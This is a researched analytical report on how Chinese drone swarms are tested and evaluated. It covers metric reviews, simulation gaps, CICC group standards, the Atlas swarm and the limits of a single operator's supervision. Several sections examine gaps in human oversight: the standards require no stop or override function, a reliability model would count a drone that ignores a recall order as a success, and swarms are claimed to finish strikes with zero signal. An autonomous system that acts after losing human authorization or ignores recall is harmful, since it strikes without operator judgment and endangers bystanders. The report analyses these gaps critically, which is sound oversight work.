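By 2024 researchers had many metrics for testing swarms but had not agreed on which to use. In *Review on current status and technology method of unmanned swarm test evaluation*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) write that the field has unclear indicators, vague standards and outdated methods. They sort the metrics in existing studies under perception, analysis, decision and action, and suggest how to choose metrics for a swarm's key technologies. They also separate basic indicators from composite ones and match them with evaluation methods.

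Their table has 14 groups containing roughly 75 metrics, depending on how one counts combined entries. Some are easy to measure, such as minimum assembly time, the rate of lost data packets and the share of targets destroyed. Others only name an ability, such as "target recognition ability," which two testers could measure quite differently. The table also includes lighting and target size, which are test conditions rather than results.

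Only three entries carry the label "safety" (安全性), all under formation assembly:

- **Detection radius**, which affects how early a drone can notice an obstacle.
- **Time cost of collision avoidance**, which seems to measure the delay that avoidance causes. A swarm that takes fewer precautions could therefore do better on it.
- **Safety level for ground impact**, the only one of the three that appears to concern people below.

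Reliability measures such as the average time between faults are also relevant to safety, but a drone with no faults can still attack a bus. The table lists survival measures for reconnaissance, attack and decoy drones, but none for bystanders.

The methods for combining these metrics can hide the few safety results that exist. In the analytic hierarchy process, which Zhao and colleagues list for setting weights, experts compare the indicators in pairs and turn their judgments into numbers. A strong result can then offset a weak one in the weighted total, as in this example with invented scores.

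| | Weight | Swarm A | Swarm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets destroyed | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Drones surviving | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Safety | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Total | | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Swarm A wins despite a very poor safety score. A minimum safety score that every swarm had to reach would prevent this.

The review also lists Chinese swarm trials, including flights in 2016 and 2017 with 67, 119 and 200 fixed-wing drones, and an exercise with 56 unmanned boats in 2018. The entries describe maneuvers such as catapult launches, gathering in the air and encirclement, but give no failure rates. A flight of 200 drones counts as one swarm trial, not 200, because the drones interact. Even a perfect flight would therefore provide almost no evidence of how rare dangerous failures are.

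### Parallel battlefields

Simulation is the obvious way to get more trials. *Dynamic Testing Architecture of Intelligent Unmanned Systems Based on Parallel Battlefields* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking simulation with physical trials throughout a system's life. The architecture combines a physical battlefield with a virtual one and a "cognitive" one, which presumably covers how people and machines judge a situation and decide what to do.

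The idea has roots in army training. Two of the researchers, Dong Zhiming and Guo Qisheng, had described a similar arrangement of real, partly simulated and virtual layers in *Study on The Theory and Technology of Parallel Training*, which they wrote with Wang Yulong at the Academy of Army Armored Force.

In the proposed test system, engineers build a detailed virtual copy of the battlefield. Red and blue forces fight in simulation, and engineers use the results to improve the models. They then transfer what works to real vehicles, a step called Sim2Real. People and machines work together throughout, and a cloud system coordinates the trials. Testers assess the results in several ways and estimate how much confidence each result deserves.

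For the swarm hunting the radar truck, engineers might set the message delay in the simulation to 0.2 seconds, then measure delays of 1.5 seconds on a flight in the mountains. They would put the longer delay into the model and simulate thousands of missions against an opposing force. If the swarm attacked a bus in some of these, they would recreate the conditions with real drones and a dummy target, fix the software and start again.

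Repeating this cycle would keep the tests up to date as the software changes. Liu and colleagues call for "integrated testing and warfare," which suggests that lessons from combat would lead to new tests. That would suit a drone that keeps learning, as long as someone stops it from using what it has learned before testing is complete. The evidence for the architecture is a feasibility analysis, not a series of trials.

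The simulated enemy has to be good as well, since a swarm can look safe and effective against a stupid opponent. A follow-up, *Method for Testing and Evaluating Intelligence Level of Virtual Forces* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), proposes grading simulated forces on a nine-level scale of intelligence. Its "4M" index covers how well they complete tasks, how well they think, how well they adapt and how efficiently they think, but has no heading for safety. The researchers demonstrate the method in a case study.

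### When a simulation is wrong

The reality gap is the difference between a simulation and the world it imitates. *仿真到现实环境的自动驾驶决策技术综述*, a review of decision-making for self-driving cars, explains that a simulator only approximates how a vehicle moves and interacts with its surroundings, so software trained only in simulation may not work on the road. In combat, an enemy will also look for conditions that the simulator left out.

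*ST1.0*, by Wu, Lian and colleagues at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy, measures one part of the gap. The researchers created simulated images of tanks as a drone would see them, trained three kinds of image detector on them, and tested the detectors on public datasets and on images from the war between Russia and Ukraine. Average precision, a score that reflects both missed tanks and false detections, fell for all the detectors as the test images came closer to real combat. The best scores on the two test sets were 54.50 percent and 42.30 percent.

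Simulated images that looked realistic and resembled the target setting produced better detectors, and mixing or augmenting good simulated data improved the detectors considerably.

The gap also limits how far simulation can reduce the number of real trials. A real swarm can fail either where the simulation fails too or where the simulation wrongly shows success, so:

chance of real failure ≤ chance of simulated failure + chance that the simulation misses a real failure

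Running a million simulated missions can make the first term on the right very small, but estimating the other term requires comparing the simulation with real flights. To show by counting alone that the simulation misses a failure in fewer than 1 in 10,000 missions, testers would need about 30,000 real missions with no missed failures. Liu and colleagues' confidence analysis would have to address this problem.

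Engineers need fewer trials where they understand the physics. They can trust a model of gravity without 30,000 flights, and a few measurements may establish how a radio signal weakens with distance. This doesn't work for target recognition, which the Beihang proofs don't cover for the same reason, or for an enemy's deception. Simulation is therefore more convincing as a way to find failures than as proof that none remain. One simulated attack on a bus, confirmed with real drones, is enough to reveal the fault in the reporting rule.

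Other Chinese testers also want to keep real flights. *Research on the Comprehensive Test Standard for UAV Swarm* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2025), from the China Aero-Polytechnology Establishment, combines real flights with live-virtual-constructive testing, which connects real equipment, people in simulators and fully simulated forces. *Recent Progress of AI-Based Intelligent Air-Confrontation Technology Test and Verification Framework* (2025), a review from the Chinese Flight Test Establishment and Northwestern Polytechnical University, notes that most results in aviation AI are still laboratory proofs of concept. According to the review, simulation can replace some test flights, but any intelligent technology needs rigorous testing in real flight before use. The stated purpose of this testing is to help air combat move from "human-in-the-loop" to "autonomous gaming," which would remove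 people from the loop.

### Effectiveness and safety

The four proposals contain very few safety measures, defined here as measures of unintended harm or of a swarm's ability to avoid it. Measures of combat effectiveness cover what a swarm achieves against an enemy, such as targets found or destroyed. Measures of survival under attack count as effectiveness measures, though a swarm that stays connected is also easier to recall.

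| Proposal | What it measures | Safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Nothing yet. They ask for an index of harms | None specified |
| Liang and colleagues | Network survival, speed of search, detection of stealth aircraft | None in the formulas |
| Zhao and colleagues | Roughly 75 metrics from earlier studies | Three, all under formation assembly |
| Liu and colleagues | Task completion and three aspects of cognition, in the 2026 index | None among the four headings |

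The low count doesn't prove that the researchers are indifferent to accidents, since test ranges have their own safety rules and some weapons tests are secret. Other Chinese papers do consider safety. For example, *Combination weighting based cloud model evaluation of autonomous capability of ground-attack UAV* includes "safety management" as one of five headings for judging a single attack drone.

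In research on swarms, *anquan* can mean security as well as safety. *Secure communication technologies for UAV swarm* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in its Chinese title and covers the security of nodes, networks, identities, communications and data. *Intelligent evaluation of the robustness of unmanned swarms in cooperative sensing scenario* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a swarm continues its task under various attacks. Both subjects matter for keeping a swarm out of enemy hands, but testing for either would not necessarily show that the swarm was attacking the wrong target.

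Metrics are usually derived from the mission, which may explain part of the imbalance. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *基于UAF的装备作战试验指标体系构建方法*, complain that badly chosen indicators turn some operational trials into little more than performance tests in extreme environments. They propose breaking a mission into small tasks and deriving the indicators from those. For the mission "destroy the radar truck," this method will produce measures of finding and hitting trucks. It should also produce a measure of mistaken attacks if the mission includes the condition "without hitting anyone else."

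Tests could also measure how reliably a swarm responds to a recall order. An operator with dozens of drones (96 in the Atlas system) can't call them back one at a time. The closest entry in Zhao and colleagues' table is "command and control efficiency," which could include how quickly a swarm obeys an order to stop. Testers could measure recall directly by cutting some of the links at random, ordering the swarm home and counting the drones that keep going. About 300 such trials in which every drone turned back would be enough to put the failure rate below 1 percent under those conditions.

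## Written requirements for reliability and testing

A developer has little reason to pay for 300 recall trials unless a customer, law or standard requires them. In 2025 the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC) issued standards that could have required them. CICC is a professional society for people who work on the methods and equipment used to direct forces and other operations. Its eight-part series on cooperating unmanned systems includes a standard for verification testing, dated 29 September. Separate standards on "complex intelligent systems" cover reliability (12 September), testability (20 November) and functional safety (20 November).

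### What a group standard can require

All of these are group standards, which in China carry codes beginning with T. Under the Standardization Law, revised in 2017, everyone must follow mandatory national standards. A society's members can agree to use its group standards, and anyone else may adopt them voluntarily. The texts often use the word 应 ("shall"), but their requirements bind only those who have chosen the standard or signed a contract that includes it. The State Council and the Central Military Commission make separate rules for military standards, whose codes begin with GJB.

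The drafters come mostly from universities and the defense industry. Beihang University is listed first among the 17 organizations that drafted CICC's *Technical requirements for reliability of complex intelligent systems* (2025), followed by institutes that serve China's shipbuilding, ordnance, aviation and military electronics industries. China Agricultural University and Britain's University of Warwick are also on the list. The test standard's drafters include the Chinese Flight Test Establishment, Beijing Institute of Technology and Ziyan, a maker of unmanned helicopters. No PLA unit or academy appears on either list.

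### What has to be reliable

CICC defines a complex intelligent system as one that senses, reasons, decides and acts in open, uncertain surroundings, using methods such as machine learning. Such a system is reliable if it keeps its performance within an acceptable range for a specified time in a specified environment, even when its input data change, a component fails or someone interferes with it.

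The requirements cover four things:

- **Data.** Developers must train the model on examples with interference, noise and combinations of the two, and record how large a share these make up. They must also test it in extreme conditions and check incoming data during use.
- **The model.** It must report how confident it is, and developers must check that its confidence matches how often it is right. They must also watch for declining performance and keep at least one stable earlier version to go back to.
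- **Software.** The system must recover from minor errors by itself and keep its core functions if an outside service fails.
- **Hardware.** Developers must limit the use of processors and memory, and show that the software works on different equipment.

Most of the more demanding analyses are optional. CICC lists 18 test techniques, along with fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of smaller failures) and mathematical proofs about a model's behavior, as methods that developers "may use."

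The CICC document contains 36 numbered formulas but sets no pass marks, so developers decide for themselves what result is good enough. Some of the formulas are useful, such as the "pass all" rate, which measures the share of cases that a system gets right under every test condition. Suppose target-recognition software identifies 90 of 100 trucks in fog, 90 with a noisy sensor and 90 when the trucks carry a deceptive paint pattern. Its average accuracy is 90 percent, but if it misses different trucks each time, its "pass all" rate is only 70 percent.

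Other formulas are wrong or badly chosen. CICC proposes to measure how closely data agree with the truth by their variance:

σ² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²

Here μ is the mean of the data, so the formula measures how much the readings differ from one another. If an enemy deceived a navigation receiver into always reporting the same position, 2 kilometers off, the variance would be zero. Parts of the text, such as a formula for the cost of downtime in yuan, also suit an online service better than a weapon.

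### What engineers must be able to see

CICC's *Technical requirements for testability of complex intelligent systems* (2025) deals with whether engineers can find a fault at all. It defines testability as how effectively, fully and repeatably people can test a system with the resources they have. One of testability's nine components is 可控性 ("controllability"), which here means that testers can set the inputs, conditions and random numbers, and then repeat the experiment. This is a third meaning of the word, besides human control and freedom from foreign suppliers.

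Observability is the most important component for finding faults. CICC requires monitoring a system's main inputs, important model behavior and decision boundaries (the points where a small change in the input changes the answer). Logs must be machine-readable, and each entry must carry an identifier that lets engineers follow a request from module to module.

Such an identifier could expose the fault in the swarm that attacked a bus after three drones reported it as a radar truck. If the identifier stayed attached to the report as the drones passed it on, engineers could see that all three reports came from one drone's error. The software could also check the identifiers before the swarm attacks, although CICC doesn't require this.

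Developers can score observability with measures such as these:

- the share of planned measurements that the system really collects
- the share of important inputs that it monitors for drift, meaning a gradual change from the data it was trained on
- the share of important decision points that appear in the logs
- the time between the start of a fault and a valid alarm

CICC sets no maximum for the last of these. Drift monitoring would help if a drone trained on summer images flew over snow, but it might detect no drift when the drone sees a bus in ordinary conditions. If the drone then struck the bus, the logs would help investigators find the cause only afterward.

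Some drones may also lack the computing power for this kind of monitoring. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration of the Development Trend of Software Support in Intelligent Weapon Systems*, write that a single drone in a swarm can only collect simple flight data and can't analyze faults in the swarm's cooperation as they happen. It has to send the data elsewhere for processing, which takes seconds when combat requires milliseconds. Jamming would presumably stop this analysis altogether.

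CICC combines all nine components into an index from 0 to 1, using weights that experts choose. A score of 0.90 or more earns an A, 0.70 meets the basic requirements, and anything below 0.60 is a serious failure. But if the nine components have equal weights, a system that scores 0.2 for observability and 1.0 for everything else would get 0.91 and earn an A, even though engineers could hardly see what it was doing.

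The text also shows signs of haste. One formula is meant to give the risk that live data will contaminate a test, but it counts the times when contamination did not happen, so a record with no contamination gives a risk of 100 percent.

### From simulation to the test range

The standard for cooperating unmanned systems is the most practical of the texts. CICC prescribes three stages of testing:

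1. **Digital simulation.** Engineers run the software in a virtual world with simulated sensors, weather and targets.
2. **Hardware in the loop.** They connect real components, such as the flight computer and radio, to the simulation and feed them late, missing or false data.
3. **Physical tests.** Real vehicles search an area, surround moving targets and work under jamming.

Each stage has the same seven steps. The testers prepare the site and equipment, check that everything works, run the test, collect the data, calculate the results, write a report and hold a review. They may start the next stage only after the system passes the review.

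The standard covers groups of 2 to 8, 9 to 20, and more than 20 vehicles. Test conditions include message delays from 50 milliseconds to 2 seconds, loss of satellite navigation and failure of group members. Testers must use at least three combinations of weather and light: a clear day, rain at dusk and fog at night. The outdoor range needs a mock town, a body of water and at least 2 by 2 kilometers of airspace.

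In many of the physical tests, testers deliberately cause a fault. They cover a satellite antenna, unplug a sensor, blow air at a drone with a portable fan or limit the movement of a control surface. They record whether the system detected the fault, how long it took to react and whether it finished its task. This could reveal many of the failures that a test in good conditions would miss.

The standard for passing the review is unclear. The numerical limits apply to the test equipment and the data. Testers need accurate reference positions both outdoors and indoors, in some cases to within 5 centimeters horizontally. They may lose no more than 1 percent of the data, and the vehicles' clocks must agree to within 10 milliseconds. Testers can therefore measure precisely how far a drone strayed from its path, but CICC sets no limit on how far it may stray. It also doesn't specify how many trials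 are enough, so a reviewer could accept as few as ten successful flights.

A companion standard on effectiveness comes closer to setting a pass mark, though its numbers are examples rather than requirements. CICC writes that industry standards usually set a minimum share of threats that a system must assess correctly before it can go into combat, "such as" 0.8, which would allow one wrong assessment in five. Its example of the longest acceptable delay in judging a situation is 200 milliseconds.

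The measures of target recognition can miss false alarms, which are the most dangerous mistakes. Under the test standard, testers divide the number of correctly identified targets by the number present. A swarm that finds the only radar truck on the range scores 100 percent, even if it also identifies a bus as a radar truck. The companion standard includes an accuracy formula that counts false alarms, but the test standard's recording table omits them.

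The final score places a system in one of three grades: "simple intelligence" (up to 0.35), "group collaboration" (above 0.35 and up to 0.75) or "swarm intelligence" (above 0.75). To reach the top grade, a swarm should avoid moving obstacles, infer an enemy's complex intentions and reorganize itself after losses. A system earns no credit on any measure for obeying a person. Faster replanning raises the score, so pausing for an officer's approval could lower it.

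### No required override or stop function

CICC's standards on reliability, testability, terminology, effectiveness and verification testing contain no general requirement that a person be able to override or stop the system. They also don't prescribe what a vehicle should do when it loses its link.

| Standard | Human override | Stop function | Lost link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | One option among several | Not required | A disturbance that testers may simulate |
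| Testability | Not required | Not required | Testers must be able to simulate data-link faults |
| Terminology | Not defined | Not defined | Part of "failure handling," with no set action |
| Effectiveness | Not measured | Not measured | Measured by how well the group keeps working |
| Verification testing | Not tested | Not tested | Testers cause it and record the result |

The reliability standard comes closest to requiring an override. Developers must decide what happens when a model has low confidence, and CICC lets them choose automatic review, human intervention or a cautious decision. A drone that always used automatic review would comply. Some tests that would be valuable for a weapon are optional. They check whether two people have to confirm an action, whether there is time to cancel it, and how well operators take over under stress.

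The closest thing to a stop test is in the verification standard, where the ground station orders certain members of a group to leave the network or go to sleep. CICC uses this to measure how quickly the remaining members rebuild their network and carry on, rather than whether an operator can stop the whole group.

CICC's terminology standard defines "failure handling" as responding quickly to events such as lost communications, so as to keep the mission continuous, safe and reliable. Returning home, landing or continuing the attack could all fit this definition. The standard's definition of "intrusion-tolerant control" calls for the system to detect an attack, encrypt its communications and switch protocols, both to prevent "loss of control" (失控) and to complete the task. This definition addresses loss of control caused by an enemy hacker, not by the machine's own behavior.

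Rules for a lost link would fit better in CICC's companion standards on autonomous planning and motion control, so CICC may have such rules even though the other texts don't include them. Rules for human takeover would fit best in CICC's *Technical requirements for functional safety of complex intelligent systems* (2025). The PDF of the testability standard contains leftover bookmarks that seem to come from a version of the functional safety text, including headings for "human-machine interaction takeover time" and the design of a "minimum-risk state," such as a safe landing. The headings don't show whether takeover is compulsory or how fast it must be.

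The reliability standard already has a formula that would suit a recall test, "probability of failure on demand", which is the number of failed requests divided by the total number of requests. If a swarm failed to respond to 3 of 1,000 recall orders, its probability of failure would be 0.3 percent. CICC would only have to require the test and set a maximum for that probability.

### Calculating the reliability of a mission

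*Task reliability evaluation method for autonomous intelligent system based on multi-agent approach* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how engineers could produce one of these numbers. Yang Cheng and Liu Hongxiao work at a shipbuilding research institute that helped draft the reliability standard, and both names appear on the standard's list of drafters. The other two researchers are from Harbin Institute of Technology.

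The method starts with a library of 25 failure modes, 18 in hardware and 7 in software. A sensor can lose sensitivity, a processor can run out of capacity, a network node can lose power, and an actuator can move too early or too late. Software can deliver data that are late, missing or out of range. The library also lists poor recognition in rain, fog or glare as a software fault.

The researchers then link each failure to its effect. Damage to a processor removes all its computing power, while electromagnetic interference only reduces it. A delayed network node makes messages arrive later, and a node without power loses them.

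The multi-agent simulation represents the sensors, networks, software, environment and target as separate programs, or agents, that exchange messages. The sensor sends a pulse, the environment weakens it, and the target reflects it. The perception software turns the echo into a distance and direction, other software identifies the target and rates the threat, and the decision software chooses a route and an action. A failure in one agent can therefore cause problems several steps later.

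Suppose recognizing a target takes 2 trillion calculations and the mission allows 0.4 seconds. A computer working normally at 10 trillion calculations per second finishes in 0.2 seconds. If a fault cuts its speed to 4 trillion, it needs 0.5 seconds and misses the deadline, so the mission may fail even though the recognition software has made no mistake.

Yang and colleagues divide a mission into six phases and set success criteria for each, 31 in all. The criteria include position errors, processing times and the share of correct threat judgments. The next table uses invented results from 10,000 simulated missions, on the assumption that a mission ends when it fails any phase.

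| Phase | Missions that start it | Missions that fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 10,000 | 100 |
| Perception and positioning | 9,900 | 150 |
| Cognition | 9,750 | 350 |
| Decision | 9,400 | 50 |
| Action | 9,350 | 70 |
| Execution | 9,280 | 80 |

In this example, 9,200 missions succeed, so the mission reliability is 92 percent, with a statistical uncertainty of about plus or minus half a percentage point. The table also shows that engineers would gain most by improving cognition, the phase in which the system recognizes targets and judges threats.

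The figure is only as good as the failure rates and criteria used to calculate it. If engineers guess how often a processor fails in combat, running more simulations won't correct the guess. If they accept 95 percent recognition accuracy, a mission can count as a success even though the system regularly misidentifies vehicles.

The simulated system also has no human operator. The decision software passes a target to the action software, which can issue a strike command, and none of the messages in the researchers' tables contains a person's approval or an order to stop. The researchers may have left people out to keep the model simple, but the result would measure how reliably the machine completes a mission, so a drone that ignored a recall order and hit its target could count as a success.

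### How much of the gap the standards fill

Chinese experts complained between 2020 and 2022 that standards for algorithms, training data and testing were missing. CICC's texts partly fill this gap by giving developers common terms, a sensible order of tests and a long list of things to measure. Developers still lack agreed limits, and data formats remain loosely defined. The test standard specifies a uniform format but gives JSON, CSV and binary files as examples, so two companies could both comply and still be unable to read each other's records.

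Other work from 2025 suggests the field is still unsettled. Peng, Ni and colleagues (2025) find existing ways of evaluating intelligent equipment inadequate, so they propose their own framework in *Construction of Intelligent Equipment Capability Evaluation System*. Its six modules are safety, survival, performance, effectiveness, support and integration. Giving safety (安全) its own module is an improvement on CICC's effectiveness standard, which places "safety control" under motion control and measures it partly by energy use.

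Chen and colleagues, writing in the journal of the PLA's Information Engineering University, also complain that the PLA has issued no relevant standards or manuals for supporting weapon software after delivery. But they describe wide use of GJB 5000B, a military standard that rates how well an organization manages software throughout its life. Thousands of defense companies are certified, and Chen and colleagues credit the standard with cutting software defects by 20 percent. The two statements are compatible, because a company can manage its software well even if no rule limits how often a drone may misidentify a target.

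The PLA may have such rules in standards that it doesn't publish. CICC's verification standard does not appear to have been meant as the final test for a weapon. It discusses enemies and combat, but its vibration, temperature and electromagnetic compatibility requirements rely on national standards for small civilian drones. A military buyer would probably want tougher tests, and could add pass marks, a stop function and rules for a lost link in a classified contract. Outsiders can't tell whether this happens, or whether the PLA uses CICC's standards at all.

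## One operator and 96 drones: the Atlas swarm

China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a large state-owned maker of military electronics, wants a single operator to control up to 96 drones in its Atlas swarm. That leaves little attention for each drone, and a stop function is useful only if somebody is watching the swarm closely enough to know when to use it. On 25 March 2026, state television broadcast what it called the first full demonstration of Atlas.

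### What the broadcast showed

Atlas consists of a launch vehicle named Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle, according to CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026). In the film, the system surveys three similar-looking targets on a test range, identifies the one that represents a command vehicle and launches drones. Zhang Wei, an engineer at an institute of intelligent technology, tells viewers that the swarm has identified the command vehicle autonomously and adds, "Next, we will carry out an autonomous strike." A drone then hits the target.

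| Function | Who performs it, according to CCTV |
|---|---|
| Choosing which drones to launch, and in what order | Adjustable for each mission, presumably by people |
| Telling the command vehicle from the other targets | The system, autonomously |
| Keeping formation and avoiding collisions | The drones, autonomously |
| Locking onto the target in flight | The drones |
| Approving the strike | Not stated |

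Zhang's "we" could mean that a person gave an order once the system had found its target, or that the software moved to its next step. The system identified the target before any drone left the launcher, so an officer could have checked the picture and approved or refused the launch.

The film is weak evidence of how well the system works. CCTV says one operator can control 96 drones but doesn't report how many flew, and part of the film is an animation. A system choosing at random among the three targets would also have picked the right one a third of the time.

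In an article summarized in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), CETC's Intelligent Technology Research Institute criticizes the industry for paying too much attention to hype and calls for more testing and realistic drills. The institute lists five core abilities of an effective swarm: survival, awareness of its surroundings, planning, carrying out the mission, and learning. The list does not include obeying an operator, and CICC's grading of swarms gives no credit for it either. The institute also wants future swarms to keep learning in action, which would make it harder for an operator to predict their behavior.

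### A kite string that may not be there

CCTV's Chinese-language text compares the operator to someone holding nearly 100 kites on one string. The comparison suggests that the operator is always connected to the drones but can only pull them all at once.

However, CETC's engineers say in a 2026 state television video that the drones can complete a mission together "even with zero signal" and can "operate entirely on their own without human controls." The video is quoted in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). The American institute finds the claims somewhat credible, partly because Chinese civilian developers have made similar ones, but those similar claims are weak evidence that the engineers' claims are true.

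On state television, the PLA has also shown one soldier controlling 200 drones launched from an earlier vehicle, Swarm-1. The drones can keep cooperating after they lose contact with the operator, according to 3DTested's *China reveals 200-strong AI drone swarm*, which draws on the South China Morning Post. "Cooperating" could mean anything from flying home in formation to finishing an attack, and that difference matters more for human control than the number of drones does.

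Before Atlas appeared, Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Ingvild Bode found "many shades of grey" in how China understands the relationship between people and weapons, despite its repeated support for a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons (*Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, 2023). Atlas fits that description, since its developers and state media present it both as a system that one person controls and as one that needs nobody. Both can be true at different moments of a mission, so it is more useful to ask which decisions the person makes, and when.

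### Ten seconds for each attack

Suppose an operator needs ten seconds to study a picture, compare it with the orders and approve one attack. Approving 96 attacks one after another would take 16 minutes. Each Swarm-2 vehicle holds 48 drones and releases one every three seconds, so two vehicles could launch all 96 in less than two and a half minutes.

Sixteen minutes is close to the worst case, because some drones may only carry sensors and several may attack the same target, which would need only one decision. But ten seconds per decision is optimistic if the operator has to ask a superior. In November 2026, writers in the PLA's newspaper complained that drone war was too fast for China's chain of command, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026).

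Requests that arrive gradually can also overwhelm one person. If each takes exactly ten seconds and they arrive at random, the average wait before the operator looks at a request is:

W = 10ρ / (2(1 − ρ)) seconds

Here ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. If requests arrive every 20 seconds on average, ρ is 0.5 and the wait is 5 seconds. If they arrive every 12 seconds, ρ is 0.83 and the wait is 25 seconds. If they arrive every 10 seconds or faster, the operator never catches up.

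The simplest way to save time is to approve attacks in groups. At ten seconds per group, an operator can review twelve groups of eight in two minutes, but has only 1.25 seconds for each target. If the software misidentifies one target in 50 and its mistakes are independent, a group of eight has a 15 percent chance of containing at least one mistake. The operator then has to find it within the ten seconds or reject the whole group.

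An officer can instead set limits before launch, such as an area, a period and a type of target, and spend no time on approvals during the flight. The limits on area and time are more dependable than the limit on targets, because the drone can check its position and clock without recognizing anything. A false satellite signal could still defeat the area limit. The officer also gives up the chance to judge anything that happens after launch. If a bus enters the area and the software mistakes it for a radar truck, the drone can attack the bus without the software detecting a breach of any limit.

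Under supervision by exception, the drones announce each planned action and carry it out unless the operator objects. If all 96 announce attacks at once and wait ten seconds, an operator who needs ten seconds to review each attack can check only one, and the other 95 go ahead without review. The software could instead refer only low-confidence cases to the operator. Reviewing five would take 50 seconds, but the operator would never see the mistakes the software made with high confidence.

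| Arrangement | Operator's time during the flight | If the link fails before the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Approve 96 attacks one by one | 16 minutes | No attack |
| Approve 12 groups of eight | 2 minutes | No attack |
| Set limits before launch | None for approvals | The attack goes ahead within the limits |
| Object within ten seconds | Enough to examine one of 96 simultaneous attacks | The attack goes ahead |

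The last column matters most if an enemy is jamming the swarm. Requiring a working link before any attack would make the last two arrangements safer, but the drones could then no longer finish a strike mission with zero signal. If CETC's engineers are right that Atlas can finish one that way, either a person authorized the attack before the link failed or no person authorized it at all.

### How many drones a person can supervise

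In experiments, the number of drones one person can supervise depends heavily on the task. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, studied experienced military drone operators in a simulated control room. Five operators first supervised five drones each, using paper checklists and a screen that showed one drone at a time. They needed five minutes to check each drone and found the work exhausting in less than an hour.

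The researchers then put all the drones on one screen and added warnings for abnormal readings. A check now took two minutes, operators noticed most faults within about five seconds, and neither figure got worse when the number of drones rose to ten. With further improvements, an operator could supervise up to 15 drones but control the missions and payloads of only three.

"Supervise" here meant watching for technical faults, such as engine trouble. Approving attacks is closer to managing missions and payloads. At Porat and colleagues' limits, 96 drones would need seven people to watch for faults and 32 to manage missions. Automation has improved a great deal since 2016, so these are not good estimates for Atlas. A better autopilot frees the operator from flying, but it does not shorten the time a person needs to judge whether a vehicle is a bus.

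Grouping drones helps operators to some extent. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants managed three drones fairly easily but found more than six harder. The software organized the drones into teams, so participants could direct a team and stay on the loop instead of managing every aircraft. This is the same tradeoff as approving attacks in groups, though on a much smaller scale than Atlas.

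Chinese researchers have studied the problem too. An older simulation at the National University of Defense Technology, based on a design for one operator and four drones, measured how long a drone that needs help waits in the operator's queue.

| Level of automation | Average wait in the queue | Time the operator is busy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest throughout | 35 seconds | 60% |
| Highest throughout | 1.1 seconds | 23% |
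| Adjusted during the mission | 13 seconds | 49% |

The university's researchers preferred the adjustable arrangement despite its longer waits. They argued that an operator with too little to do loses track of the situation and then responds slowly when a drone needs help. The simulation involved no human operators and didn't measure that extra delay, so the preference rests on earlier research. Still, their argument is a good reason to doubt that the most automated swarm is the easiest to supervise.

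More recent Chinese work concerns crewed aircraft whose pilots also direct drones. Because additional drones easily overload the pilot, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) varied the blur and contrast of the background on the pilot's situation map in a simulation designed to cause overload. Low or medium blur worked best under a lighter load, and medium or high blur under a heavier one, with medium contrast in both cases. Blurring helps by giving the pilot less to look at, but a designer would have to make sure that the blurred background held nothing important. Qu, Chen and colleagues (2026) at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University also evaluated displays for such teams in *A study on design and multimodal evaluation of intuitive interfaces*.

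A display could adapt to the operator if the computer could detect when the operator was overloaded. In *Event-related potential characteristics of human/unmanned aerial vehicle cooperative commanders*, Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of overload in the brain's electrical activity by comparing 17 people under low and high workload. One response, the P300, which researchers associate with attention, differed at two of six electrode positions, with p-values of 0.033 and 0.026. Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for six comparisons, and another response showed no significant difference at any of four positions. These results are too weak for a swarm's software to rely on when adjusting the operator's workload.

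Even an operator who has plenty of time may approve whatever the software proposes. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, tried to detect this excessive trust from eye movements. Ten participants at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, a civilian school, watched a map of moving targets, including aircraft and weapons, and accepted or rejected automated alerts. The software was set to be right 50, 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, and participants knew the rate. They judged 30 alerts at each level and rated their trust after every six.

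The team used these data to train a model that estimates whether a person trusts the software too much, too little or about the right amount. The lengths of fixations and of the jumps between them were among the most useful signs. A swarm's control station might use such a model to slow down an operator who had stopped looking. To avoid overloading people, however, the researchers showed no more than ten targets at once and left at least five seconds between alerts. At that pace, 96 alerts would take nearly eight minutes. The method would need testing under the load that a large swarm might place on one operator.

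Trust can also fall too far. *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance*, a paper from Beijing Jiaotong University, reports that automation failures reduce operators' performance, increase their workload and damage their trust. An Atlas operator would therefore have more work just when the software had become less reliable, and would have little attention to spare while supervising 96 drones.

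### Are the safeguards missing or only unseen?

If the operator can't examine each attack, the swarm's design has to prevent more of the mistakes. In the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026), Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at Cambridge University's Central Asia Forum, looks for such safeguards. "Compliance by design" means turning the law of armed conflict into technical features and checkable procedures from the start of a weapon's development. For example, the law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, so a designer might make a drone hold its fire when its identification of a target is uncertain.

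Mako names several features that American companies are developing and that are "hard to find" in Chinese programs:

- **Runtime monitors** check a system's behavior against fixed limits while it operates, and can block an action or switch to a safer mode.
- **Decision logs** record what the system detected and why it acted.
- **Proportionality measures** would show how the system weighed expected harm to civilians against military advantage.
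- **Independent legal reviews** would leave documents that someone outside the program could examine.

Mako cites Atlas to argue that technological advantage and rapid fielding take priority over such safeguards in China. Mako also writes that one operator directed up to 96 drones in the demonstration, while CCTV described only what an operator can do.

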